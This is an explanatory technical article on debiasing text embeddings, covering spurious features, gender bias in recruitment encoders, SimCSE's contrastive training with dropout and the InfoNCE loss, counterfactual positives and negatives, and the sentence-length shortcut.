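# Debiasing text representations with contrastive learning and counterfactual augmentation

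## Text embeddings, spurious features and contrastive learning

A text encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, with several hundred or several thousand dimensions. Computers can compare, sort and group embeddings far more easily than raw text, so search engines, document classifiers and recruitment software rely on them. But an embedding can also hold information that a task should not use, such as the applicant's gender in the embedding of a CV or the director's name in that of a film review. One line of research tries to remove such information with contrastive learning and counterfactuals. Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of texts whose embeddings should be close together or far apart. Counterfactuals are texts edited in one respect and otherwise left the same.

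### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

Most current encoders are transformers, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how they turn text into a vector. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a vector for each token that depends on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Finally, the model reduces the token vectors to one, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special token that serves as a summary.

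Cosine similarity compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

A search system embeds the query, compares it with the stored embeddings of the documents and returns the documents with the highest cosine similarity. Detecting duplicates and grouping documents by topic work in much the same way. In classification, a second model, often a small one, takes the embedding as its input and predicts a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. Because the embedding is its only input, this model cannot use information the encoder dropped, but it can exploit any information the encoder kept, including information nobody wanted kept.

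Recruitment software uses embeddings in both ways. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues at the French freelancing company Malt treat hiring as search in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), where a client's project brief is the query and the encoder ranks freelancers' profiles by how well they fit it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys study the other use in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), where a small network predicts an applicant's suitability score from the embedding of their biography, along with facts such as education and previous experience.

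Cosine similarity only roughly measures how close two texts are in meaning, because it depends on how the encoder was trained. Baidya gives the example of an encoder trained to match paraphrases, which will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, since the two share few words. Surface wording also affects similarity more than one might expect. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on physical quantities, and in the two they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Opposite opinions on one subject can also have similar embeddings. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that similarities among related texts, including texts of opposite sentiment, typically fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide. A one-word edit that reverses the meaning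 of a sentence may therefore hardly change its embedding, unless the encoder was trained to distinguish such edits.

### Spurious features

*C2L*, by Choi, Jeong and colleagues, uses the review "This Spielberg film was wonderful" as its opening example. Suppose that a dataset of film reviews, labelled "positive" or "negative", happens to contain many positive reviews of Steven Spielberg's films. "Spielberg" and "wonderful" then both predict a positive label, and a classifier may well come to depend on both. Only "wonderful" determines the label, because replacing it with "dreadful" makes the review negative, while replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name does not change the reviewer's opinion. "Spielberg" is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it.

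The example comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), which fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews and examined the weight it gave each word. The name of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger weight towards "negative" than the word "failure". Ordinary testing tends to miss this kind of fault. If the test reviews come from the same collection as the training reviews, the correlation holds in both, and the classifier's accuracy looks fine. The errors appear in reviews of a bad Spielberg film, or in the occasional sentence that praises Seagal.

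Whether a feature is spurious is partly a matter of judgement. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. One of their examples is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and whose prediction changes when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, is replaced with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances. They argue that whether genre is fair evidence about a rating depends on what the prediction is for. They want a model to be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the irrelevant feature changes, and the same requirement can be applied to an embedding.

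Invariance is sometimes the wrong goal, though, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) explains why by comparing a director's name with the word "not". In natural language inference, a common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often write contradictions by negating the first sentence, so "not" strongly predicts the label "contradiction". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets "not" has learned a false rule, but it still needs the word to label some pairs correctly. For example, if the first sentence says that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, which is impossible to tell with "not" blanked out.

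Joshi and colleagues describe the distinction in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to a text would produce the label. The director's name is neither, while negation is often necessary but not sufficient. An encoder that no longer represents negation performs worse than one that relies on it too heavily.

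### Social attributes

A social attribute is a trait of people, such as gender, race or religion, that an embedding may encode. The standard example of the harm this can do is in predicting occupations. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence, which contained the job title. One of their illustrations is the biography of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. Its mention of patient support is good evidence that Lee is a nurse, but "she" and "Nancy" are also evidence, because most nurses are women. Because of the same dependence, a classifier recognises surgeons less often when their biographies use "she" and "her", as *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) notes.

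Errors of this kind can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 60 of the 80 men but only 10 of the 20 women. A recruiter who searches for surgeons with this classifier gets 70 names, 10 of them women's. Women make up one in five of the surgeons but one in seven of the results. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that whenever a gender is in the minority in an occupation and the classifier recognises its members less often, its share of the people correctly found is smaller than its share of the occupation.

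Deleting names and pronouns before the text reaches the encoder helps, but other words still reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the practice to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found the same with newer encoders, some of them commercial. After the deletions, a classifier could still predict the applicant's gender from the embeddings and the rest of the CV data with accuracy well above chance. This is a reason to change the embedding as well as the text.

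In both the gender problem and the Spielberg problem, a model relies on a feature that is correlated with the label but does not determine it, as gender is with being a nurse. Wang and Culotta drew this connection earlier for classifiers of abusive comments, which can treat the names of ethnic groups as signs of abuse because abusive people often target those groups. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) then applied a single training method to both problems. When the irrelevant feature is a person's sex or race, the invariance that Veitch and colleagues define becomes counterfactual fairness, an existing definition under which a decision should be the same had the person belonged to another group.

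"Spielberg" and gender are unwanted features for different reasons. "Spielberg" is unreliable. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) attributes the problem with spurious correlations to their instability, since the link between feature and label may hold in one setting and fail in another. A model that stops using the director's name may lose a little accuracy on the original dataset, but it stands to gain on other directors' films, so anyone who cares only about accuracy has a motive to remove the feature. Gender, however, may be reliable. If most nurses are women this year and next, a classifier that uses "she" as evidence of nursing will be more accurate in both years than one that does not. The objection is then a moral one, that people lose opportunities because of a pattern they did not choose, and testing accuracy on new data will not reveal the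 problem.

Removing a social attribute can therefore reduce accuracy in a way that removing a director's name does not. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) describes a version of this result that Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019. If groups differ in how often the label applies to them, no classifier built on a representation uncorrelated with group membership can be as accurate as the best possible classifier. Whether to accept that loss is up to whoever deploys the system.

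### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning pulls the embedding of a text towards that of another text, called its positive, and pushes it away from those of other texts, called its negatives. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, describe the aim as drawing close neighbours together and moving everything else apart. At each step, the encoder embeds a batch of texts, and a loss function compares their similarities. The loss is low when the original text is much more similar to its positive than to its negatives, and training adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to lower it. The negatives are often simply the other texts in the batch, on the assumption that two texts picked at random have little to do with each other.

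The encoder gets only the pairs, not a list of features the embedding should contain. Training tends to weaken features that differ between an original and its positive, because relying on them raises the loss. It tends to strengthen features that differ between an original and its negatives, because they help tell the two apart.

A common way to get positive pairs is augmentation, which means making an altered copy of a text, or of its encoding, for training. The idea took hold first with images, where a cropped, rotated or recoloured photograph still shows the same thing. According to the review article *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), the augmentations that create the positive pairs entirely determine what such an encoder ignores. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that the same augmentation can help with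 one task and hurt another. Training on rotated copies may help with aerial photographs, which have no natural top, but it would ruin a program meant to detect which way up a photograph is. Likewise, an encoder trained on recoloured copies has trouble telling a red car from a yellow one.

The problem is harder with text, because few changes are sure to be harmless. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding et al., 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film a "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller". Replacing "ultimately" with "lastly" preserves the verdict, but a similarly small edit, replacing "unsatisfying" with "satisfying", reverses it.

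### Ignoring an edit or noticing it

A counterfactual is a text edited in one respect and otherwise left the same. For example, *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) changes "he" to "she" in a sentence about someone who is good at basketball. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in the Spielberg review is another example. Some researchers, including Choi and colleagues, reserve the word for edits that affect the label, but the wider sense covers both examples. Counterfactual augmentation adds such texts to the training data. Counterfactuals can also be used only for testing, as Jouanneau and colleagues do with pairs of freelancer profiles that differ only in gender cues such as pronouns, gendered job titles and, in languages like French, grammatical agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their pairs do not vary indirect signals such as career gaps.

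In contrastive learning, a counterfactual can serve as a positive, which trains the encoder to keep the embedding nearly unchanged after the edit, or as a negative, which trains it to move the embedding. For the Spielberg review, it seems clear that the copy with another director's name should be a positive and the copy with "dreadful" a negative. Reversing the two would produce an encoder that groups reviews by director, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the film. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to remove gender from the embedding will make the "she" sentence a positive for the "he" sentence. Using it as a negative would make the embedding encode gender more strongly than before.

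CLINE contains some evidence against treating every edited copy as a positive. Before proposing their own method, Wang, Ding and colleagues trained two widely used language models to keep their answers fixed under small disturbances of the input. This training made the models better at withstanding swaps of similar words, but worse on texts that people had minimally rewritten to change the correct answer. CLINE therefore uses copies altered by synonyms as positives and copies altered by antonyms or random words as negatives.

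*RePair* (2026) turns a search encoder's mistakes into training examples. When a search returns the wrong item, a generative model edits that item just enough to make it fit the query, and the edited copy becomes a positive for the query. The two items are almost identical and differ only in the detail the encoder missed.

Whether a counterfactual should serve as a positive or a negative depends on the task as well as the edit. An encoder used to score job applicants should treat "he" and "she" as interchangeable, but one used to search for biographies of women chemists needs to tell them apart. Another option is to leave the distance between a counterfactual and its original unconstrained, and require only that two related sentences be as similar to each other after the edit as they were before it.

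Three methods applied these ideas to text in close succession. SimCSE (2021) provided a simple way to train sentence encoders with contrastive learning. FairFil (2021) uses the gender-swapped sentence as a positive, and C2L (2022) masks the word that decides the label and uses the result as a negative.

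## How SimCSE trains a sentence encoder with dropout

SimCSE avoids the risk of an edit changing a sentence's meaning by passing the same unedited sentence through the encoder twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, makes the two embeddings slightly different. This worked better than any of the text edits Gao and colleagues tried, and many later sentence encoders build on it.

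### The training procedure

Gao and colleagues started from BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained to fill in missing words, or from RoBERTa, a later variant. Both models use dropout by default. During training, dropout sets a random tenth of the activations in certain layers to zero, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. The set of activations chosen to be zeroed is called a dropout mask, and it is unrelated to masking words.

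Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of sentences, 64 in the standard setting for BERT.
2. Encode every sentence twice, with a new random dropout mask each time. The two embeddings of a sentence come out close but not identical.
3. For each sentence, treat its second embedding as the positive and the second embeddings of the other 63 sentences as the negatives.
4. Compute the loss, adjust the encoder's weights to lower it, and move on to the next batch.

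The other 63 sentences are in-batch negatives. They add no work for the encoder, which has to embed them anyway. However, two sentences in a batch may happen to mean nearly the same thing, and training then pushes apart two embeddings that should be close. Such a pair, called a false negative, should be rare among 64 random sentences from an encyclopedia, but it is a constant concern in the larger and more repetitive datasets that developers use today.

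Gao and colleagues trained the encoder in one pass through a million random sentences from English Wikipedia, without labels. After training, they switched dropout off, so a sentence always gets the same embedding.

### The InfoNCE loss

The loss in the fourth step is InfoNCE. Its name comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that fits a model by making it pick out real data from noise. For sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ sentences, the loss is

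$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i^+$ are the first and second embeddings of sentence $i$, $h_j^+$ is the second embedding of sentence $j$, and sim is cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ (tau) is a positive number that the researcher fixes in advance. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole batch, so it includes the positive and the $N-1$ negatives.

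The fraction is the probability of picking the correct second embedding out of the $N$ candidates, if the odds of picking a candidate grow exponentially with its similarity to $h_i$. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. If all 64 candidates are equally similar to $h_i$, the loss is log 64, or about 4.2.

In a batch of three sentences, for example, the first embedding of one sentence might have a similarity of 0.8 to its positive, and of 0.7 and 0.2 to the two negatives. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.05 gives 16, 14 and 4, whose exponentials are roughly 8,886,000, 1,203,000 and 55. The fraction is 8,886,000 divided by their sum of 10,089,000, or about 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

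The temperature determines how much a given difference in similarity affects the loss. At a temperature of 1, the same three similarities give a fraction of 0.41 and a loss of 0.90, although the positive is still the closest. In a batch of 64, the loss at that temperature could never come near zero, because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Even with the positive at 1 and all 63 negatives at 0, the loss would be about 3.2.

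A low temperature also concentrates training on the nearest negatives, because the force pushing a negative away is proportional to its share of the denominator. In the example, the negative at 0.7 has a share of 12% and the one at 0.2 about five millionths, so training on this batch teaches the encoder almost nothing about the distant sentence. But if the temperature is too low, the loss nearly vanishes as soon as the positive's similarity is slightly higher than the negatives'. At 0.01, the example's lead of 0.1 gives a loss of only about 0.00005.

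### Comparing ways to make a positive

Gao and colleagues compared dropout with other augmentations on the development set of STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, which consists of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The score is Spearman's correlation, times 100, between the pairs' cosine similarities and their human ratings. A score of 100 means that both rank the pairs in the same order.

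| How the positive differs from the original | STS-B score |
|---|---|
| Different dropout mask only | 82.5 |
| 10% of the sentence's length cropped | 77.8 |
| One word replaced with a synonym | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| 15% of words replaced by a language model | 62.2 |
| No difference: same dropout mask on both copies | 43.6 |

The edited copies also had different dropout masks, and adding the edits to dropout lowered the score. Heavier edits lowered it more. Cropping 30% of the sentence reduced the score to 63.6, and deleting 30% of the words reduced it to 68.2. An older method, which uses the next sentence in the document as the positive, scored 67.1.

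The language model's replacements score low because BERT predicts words that fit the gap, even if they change the sentence's meaning. In a sentence about a film, it can replace "wonderful" with "dreadful", and the loss then pulls together two sentences with opposite meanings. The five-point drop from replacing a single word with a synonym is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues used an automatic tool to pick the synonyms, and some of its choices may have been poor, but they did not test this.

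The score also depends on the dropout rate, and the default of 0.1 gave the best result. A rate of 0.05 gave 81.1 and a rate of 0.2 gave 80.5. A rate of 0.5, which switches off half the activations, gave 71.0, about the same as no dropout (71.1).

### Alignment and uniformity

To explain these results, Gao and colleagues used two measures that Wang and Isola had proposed in 2020. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of texts that should be close together. Uniformity describes how evenly the embeddings of all texts spread out:

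$$\ell_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 \qquad \ell_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

In these formulas, $f(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$, scaled to length 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over positive pairs for alignment and over random pairs of texts for uniformity. Lower is better for both. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a positive pair with a similarity of 0.8 contributes 0.4 to alignment. If an encoder gave every text the same embedding, its alignment would be 0, the best possible value, but its uniformity would also be 0, the worst possible value. If random texts had perpendicular embeddings, uniformity would be −4.

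Before contrastive training, BERT's embeddings have good alignment but poor uniformity. They crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. The InfoNCE loss acts on both properties. Minimizing it raises the numerator, which draws the two copies of a sentence together, and lowers the other terms in the denominator, which spreads different sentences out.

When both copies of a sentence have the same dropout mask, their embeddings are identical and their similarity is 1 whatever the encoder's weights are. The numerator of the loss is then constant, so the encoder can lower the loss only by pushing different sentences apart. Gao and colleagues measured alignment and uniformity every ten training steps, using STS-B pairs that people had rated above 4 as positives. Uniformity improved in every version. But with no dropout, or with the same mask on both copies,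 alignment became drastically worse because sentences with similar meanings also moved apart. With different masks, alignment held steady because the encoder had to keep two slightly different versions of each sentence together while separating the sentence from the rest of the batch.

This explanation doesn't account for why the score is 71.1 without dropout but only 43.6 with a shared mask, since the two copies of a sentence are identical in both settings. One plausible reason is that the shared masks still differ randomly between sentences. The encoder can then spread sentences out by amplifying the effects of their masks, which have nothing to do with meaning, and the positive pairs don't raise the loss because both copies have the same mask.

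A later experiment fits this idea. In *SimCSE++*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of dropout noise separately for positives and negatives. They reduced the noise by averaging ten embeddings of the same sentence, each computed with its own mask. Less noise in the positives lowered the average score on seven similarity datasets from 76.25 to 65.55, while less noise in the negatives raised it to 77.06. They concluded that a positive pair needs some variety, while noise in a negative pair only makes the comparison less precise. Because ten passes per sentence take a lot of computation, they recommend turning dropout off instead when computing similarities to the negatives.

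Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why contrastive training should widen the cone. As the number of negatives grows towards infinity, InfoNCE splits into a term for alignment and a term that pushes random texts apart:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

Here $x^-$ is a random text, and the product $f(x)^\top f(x^-)$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings of length 1. By Jensen's inequality, the term for random texts is at least the average cosine similarity of all pairs divided by $\tau$, so lowering this term lowers an upper bound on the average similarity.

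The pairwise similarities between all the texts form a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how far the embeddings extend along different directions. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of texts, because every text has a similarity of 1 to itself. If all the similarities are positive, their sum is at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue. Lowering the sum therefore tends to lower the biggest eigenvalue, and the others must then grow to keep the total fixed, so the embeddings use more directions. The argument holds only roughly in practice, because it assumes infinitely many negatives and training used 63, and because most but not all of the similarities are positive.

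Adding a term to the loss to spread information over more dimensions is difficult. Xu and colleagues tried Barlow Twins, a method from image recognition that reduces the correlation between the dimensions of an embedding. Adding it to SimCSE lowered the average score from 76.25 to 64.05. They attribute the drop to the batch size. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, but a correlation matrix computed from 64 sentences has a rank of at most 64, so training can never make all 768 dimensions independent. When they padded each batch with 704 random vectors, the score recovered to 76.08, which supports their explanation but is no improvement over SimCSE.

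### What the similarity score rewards

Gao and colleagues selected dropout because it gave the highest score on the STS-B development set. They used the same set to choose the learning rate, the batch size, the temperature and when to stop training. They also used it to decide how to read the embedding from BERT. They placed an extra layer on top during training and removed it afterwards, which scored 82.5, against 81.7 with the layer kept.

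They rely on similarity data because they see grouping sentences of similar meaning as the main purpose of a sentence embedding. SimCSE raised the average score across seven similarity datasets from 56.70 for plain averaged BERT embeddings to 76.25, compared with 72.05 for the best earlier method without labels.

The gains were much smaller on classification. Gao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the frozen embeddings for seven tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The average accuracy was 85.81%, against 84.94% for averaged BERT embeddings. Accuracy at sorting questions by type, one of the seven tasks, fell from 92.80% to 89.80%. Keeping BERT's original word-prediction training as an additional objective improved average classification accuracy but lowered the STS-B score, so selecting by classification accuracy would probably have led to a different encoder.

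Neither kind of test shows which features the encoder relies on. An STS-B score of 82.5 measures how well the similarities agree with human ratings overall, but an encoder could score high and still place two sentences closer together because both contain "she". Dropout makes this a real possibility because both copies of a sentence contain exactly the same words. The director's name and the pronouns are therefore the same in every positive pair and often differ between the sentence and its negatives, so these features help to lower the loss. Sentence length helps in the same way, and later researchers set out to remove that shortcut.

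### Entailment pairs and hard negatives

Supervised SimCSE replaces the dropout copies with pairs of human-written sentences from two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. For each starting sentence, called the premise, crowdworkers wrote one sentence that must be true if the premise is true (an entailment), one that might be true, and one that must be false (a contradiction). For "A man is riding a small boat in a harbour", the entailment could be "Someone is on the water" and the contradiction "The man is asleep at home".

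Gao and colleagues first tested which labelled data makes the best positives. The 314,000 entailment pairs scored 84.9 on STS-B, ahead of duplicate questions from the website Quora (81.8) and different captions for the same photograph (81.4). Five million paraphrases produced by machine translation scored only 78.7, less than dropout without any labels. They suggest that the entailment pairs did well because their quality is high and the two sentences share fewer words. Vocabulary overlap was 39%, against 60% for the Quora questions and 55% for the paraphrases. An encoder cannot match such pairs by shared words alone, so training on them should encourage it to represent meaning. MABEL, a later method for removing gender bias, also starts from entailment pairs.

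They then added the contradictions as hard negatives, which are negatives that resemble the original and are therefore difficult to tell from a positive. The loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

where $h_i$ is now the embedding of the premise, $h_i^+$ that of its entailment and $h_i^-$ that of its contradiction. Every premise has its own contradiction as a negative, together with the entailments and contradictions of all the other premises. With the batch size of 512 that Gao and colleagues used, that makes 1,023 negatives.

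Using contradictions as hard negatives raised the score from 84.9 to 86.2. Halving or doubling the weight of a premise's own contradiction made almost no difference, and adding the sentences that might be true as further hard negatives lowered the score to 85.3. When Gao and colleagues used the contradictions as positives instead, the encoder scored only 77.6. This encoder still agreed fairly well with human similarity ratings even though it had learned to place contradictions close together, so most of the score evidently comes from recognising that two sentences are about the same thing.

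The temperature of 0.05 also comes from experiments on STS-B, in which this version of the model scored 86.2 at 0.05, 85.4 at 0.01, 82.0 at 0.1 and 64.0 at 1.

On the seven similarity datasets, supervised SimCSE averaged 81.57, and the version without labels averaged 76.25. These scores don't establish whether the encoder learned what makes a contradiction false. Many of the contradictions negate the premise, so the encoder can separate them by detecting the word "not" as well as by representing their meaning.

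### How current models build their pairs

SimCSE's results date from 2021. The leading embedding models of 2025 and 2026 are adapted from large language models and have up to billions of parameters, but their developers still train them with variants of InfoNCE. The biggest change is in where the pairs come from. In published recipes, the positive is a different text, usually a passage that answers a query, rather than a second copy of the same sentence.

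*Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained its embedding model in two stages. The first used titles and passages from a web collection of about a billion pages, with each title as the query and its passage as the positive. These pairs are noisy but plentiful, and the only negatives were other passages in the batch. The second stage used smaller, cleaner datasets for specific tasks, many with hard negatives. Google's language model Gemini wrote some of the queries for web passages, and a second Gemini step discarded unrealistic ones. Gemini also removed pairs from human-labelled datasets where the positive or the negative was wrong.

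To find hard negatives, Lee and colleagues first trained an encoder without them. They used it to retrieve the passages nearest to each query, then had Gemini score how well each passage answered the query. The lowest-scoring passage made the best hard negative because it was close to the query in the embedding space but, given its low score, unlikely to be a correct answer.

Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, kept this structure for a model that also embeds images, audio and video. Each training example has a query, a positive target and, optionally, a hard negative. The other positive targets in the batch serve as further negatives, except where two examples have the same query or the same target. This exception matters for classification, where the targets are labels. With only two labels, about half the batch would otherwise be false negatives. The developers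 compute the loss on the full 3,072-number embedding and on shortened versions, such as the first 768 numbers, so that users can shorten embeddings to save space.

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) relied much more on synthetic pairs in *Qwen3 Embedding*. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote about 150 million of them. For search, it received a document and descriptions of people who might look for it, chose one, and wrote a query that person would type, with a set length, difficulty and language. Zhang and colleagues used all the pairs in the first stage and about 12 million in the second, where they kept only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter probably removes many bad pairs, but it also removes pairs that the encoder wrongly rates as dissimilar, which are the ones that could correct it.

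The two companies disagree about which negatives to use. Zhang and colleagues compare each query with the other queries in the batch as well as with documents. Lee and colleagues dropped the comparisons between queries because they lowered performance on most tasks, which they attributed to false negatives. Zhang and colleagues instead handle false negatives by having the loss ignore any negative whose similarity is more than 0.1 above that of the positive. For example, if the positive scores 0.6, the loss ignores a supposedly irrelevant document that scores 0.75. This is right if the document does answer the query, but if the encoder has made a bad mistake, the mistake goes uncorrected. On the multilingual part of MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding tests, the largest Qwen3 encoder scored 70.58 and Gemini Embedding 2 scored 69.9, but the two models differ in too many other ways for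 these scores to show which choice of negatives is better.

Other recent models change the loss in smaller ways. The Russian-language encoder family in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses the Qwen3 formula with a temperature of 0.02. After the first stage, training drops in-batch negatives and compares each query with a fixed group of eight candidates. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a small model from Google, adds a term to the contrastive loss that spreads the embeddings out over the space, to train for uniformity directly.

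Language models can also write the hard negatives, which brings back the problem of shortcuts. According to *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), negatives from a language model carry traces of how it writes. The encoder can learn to push away texts with those traces, whether or not they answer the query. Counterfactuals written by a language model could have the same problem.

Synthetic data can still help a great deal. Shanbhogue and colleagues report that it raised their model's average on three code-search tests from 73.0 to 86.3, although most of the gain came from one test, which rose from 57.9 to 92.3. They do not separate the effect of synthetic queries from that of synthetic negatives. If a language model writes the positives too, its style no longer distinguishes them from the negatives, which might explain why the shortcut does not always appear.

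Developers still mostly choose between training methods by benchmark. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, presents NVIDIA's newest open models with their standing on the search benchmark RTEB at the end of November 2026. Lee and colleagues were more careful than most about interpreting scores. They left out many training datasets from the same sources as the MTEB tests because these datasets improved results only on their own test data. They attribute this mainly to overlap between training and test data or to biases in the datasets.

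Training for search also affects debiasing. Someone who searches for "Spielberg's best films" wants passages about Spielberg, so the positive for that query will usually contain his name, and most of the negatives will not. The encoder therefore learns to represent the name strongly, which is useful for search. However, a film review classifier that uses the same embedding can then use the name as a spurious feature.

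## What dropout and masking leave in the embedding

The two dropout copies of a sentence share its pronouns, its length and every other surface feature, so SimCSE's loss can reward an encoder for keeping features the task does not need.

### Two nurses in one batch

Take a batch of only two sentences, "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse". Suppose that the two dropout copies of "He is a nurse" have a similarity of 0.98, and that its similarity to "She is a nurse" is 0.95, because the sentences differ in one word. At SimCSE's temperature of 0.05, the loss for "He is a nurse" is

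$$-\log\frac{e^{0.98/0.05}}{e^{0.98/0.05}+e^{0.95/0.05}} = \log\left(1+e^{-0.6}\right) \approx 0.44$$

If training lowers the similarity between the two sentences to 0.6 and the positive pair stays at 0.98, the loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-7.6})$, or about 0.0005. The sentences differ only in their pronoun, so the encoder can lower their similarity only by giving the pronoun more influence on the embedding.

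An encoder that ignored gender would have a higher loss than in either case. It would give both sentences the same embedding apart from dropout noise, so the positive would on average be no closer than the negative. The loss would then be about log 2, or 0.69, and the encoder could lower it only by encoding gender.

In a full batch of 64, the other 62 sentences barely change this calculation. If each had a similarity of 0.2 to "He is a nurse", together they would add only about 0.00001 to the loss. But a random batch will seldom contain two sentences as alike as those in the example. With a million training sentences in random order, the chance that two particular sentences share a batch is about one in 16,000. The encoder can easily tell "He is a nurse" from a sentence about a railway bridge without using gender. Ordinary training on Wikipedia therefore puts much less pressure on the encoder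 to keep gender than the example does, although it gives the encoder no reason to drop gender either. Near-identical sentences share a batch more often when developers search for hard negatives or have a language model write them.

### The sentence-length shortcut

Length is a more common shortcut than gender because it differs between sentences in almost every batch. A transformer marks each token with its position, so the encoder can represent the sentence's length. Two dropout copies of a sentence always have the same length, while two random sentences usually differ in length. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that language models can also pick up a length bias when classifying text from examples in a prompt, even if the average lengths of the classes differ by only a few tokens.

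In *ESimCSE*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested whether SimCSE overrates the similarity of sentences that are close in length. They split the sentence pairs in seven similarity datasets by whether the two lengths differed by more than three, then measured how far SimCSE's cosine similarities exceeded the human ratings in each group, with both on a scale of 100. SimCSE overrated the pairs of similar length by 18.18 points and the others by 16.34, a gap of 1.84.

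Wu and colleagues address this with word repetition. During training, the model encodes each sentence once unchanged and once with some tokens doubled, as in "I like like this apple". The number of doubled tokens is random, up to about a third of the sentence in the best setting. The positive then usually has a different length from the original but much the same meaning. They also added momentum contrast, which keeps embeddings from earlier batches and reuses them as extra negatives. With both changes, the gap fell from 1.84 to 0.71, and the average score on the seven datasets rose from 76.25 to 78.27.

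The smaller average gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, was 3.2 points both before and after the repair. Two datasets, with gaps of about 7 and 8 points, account for most of the original average. In another, SimCSE overrated pairs of different length more than the other pairs, by about 5 points. After the repair, the gap ran in this opposite direction in four of the seven datasets.

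Some of these gaps may have little to do with length. An encoder tends to overrate dissimilar pairs most, because unrelated sentences rarely have a cosine similarity as low as zero, so a group that happens to contain more dissimilar pairs will show a larger excess. Word repetition by itself raised the score on the STS-B development set from 82.45 to 84.09, but the gap does not establish why.

Using negatives of the same length could also remove the shortcut, because the model could not tell them apart by length. Wu and colleagues tried grouping the training sentences by length and drawing each batch from one group. The STS-B scores ranged from 81.92 to 83.00, close to SimCSE's. They suggest that shuffling only within a group gave each sentence too narrow a range of negatives. However, the boundaries between their groups lay between 3 and 8, and most encyclopedia sentences are longer than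 that, so the top group must still have mixed many lengths.

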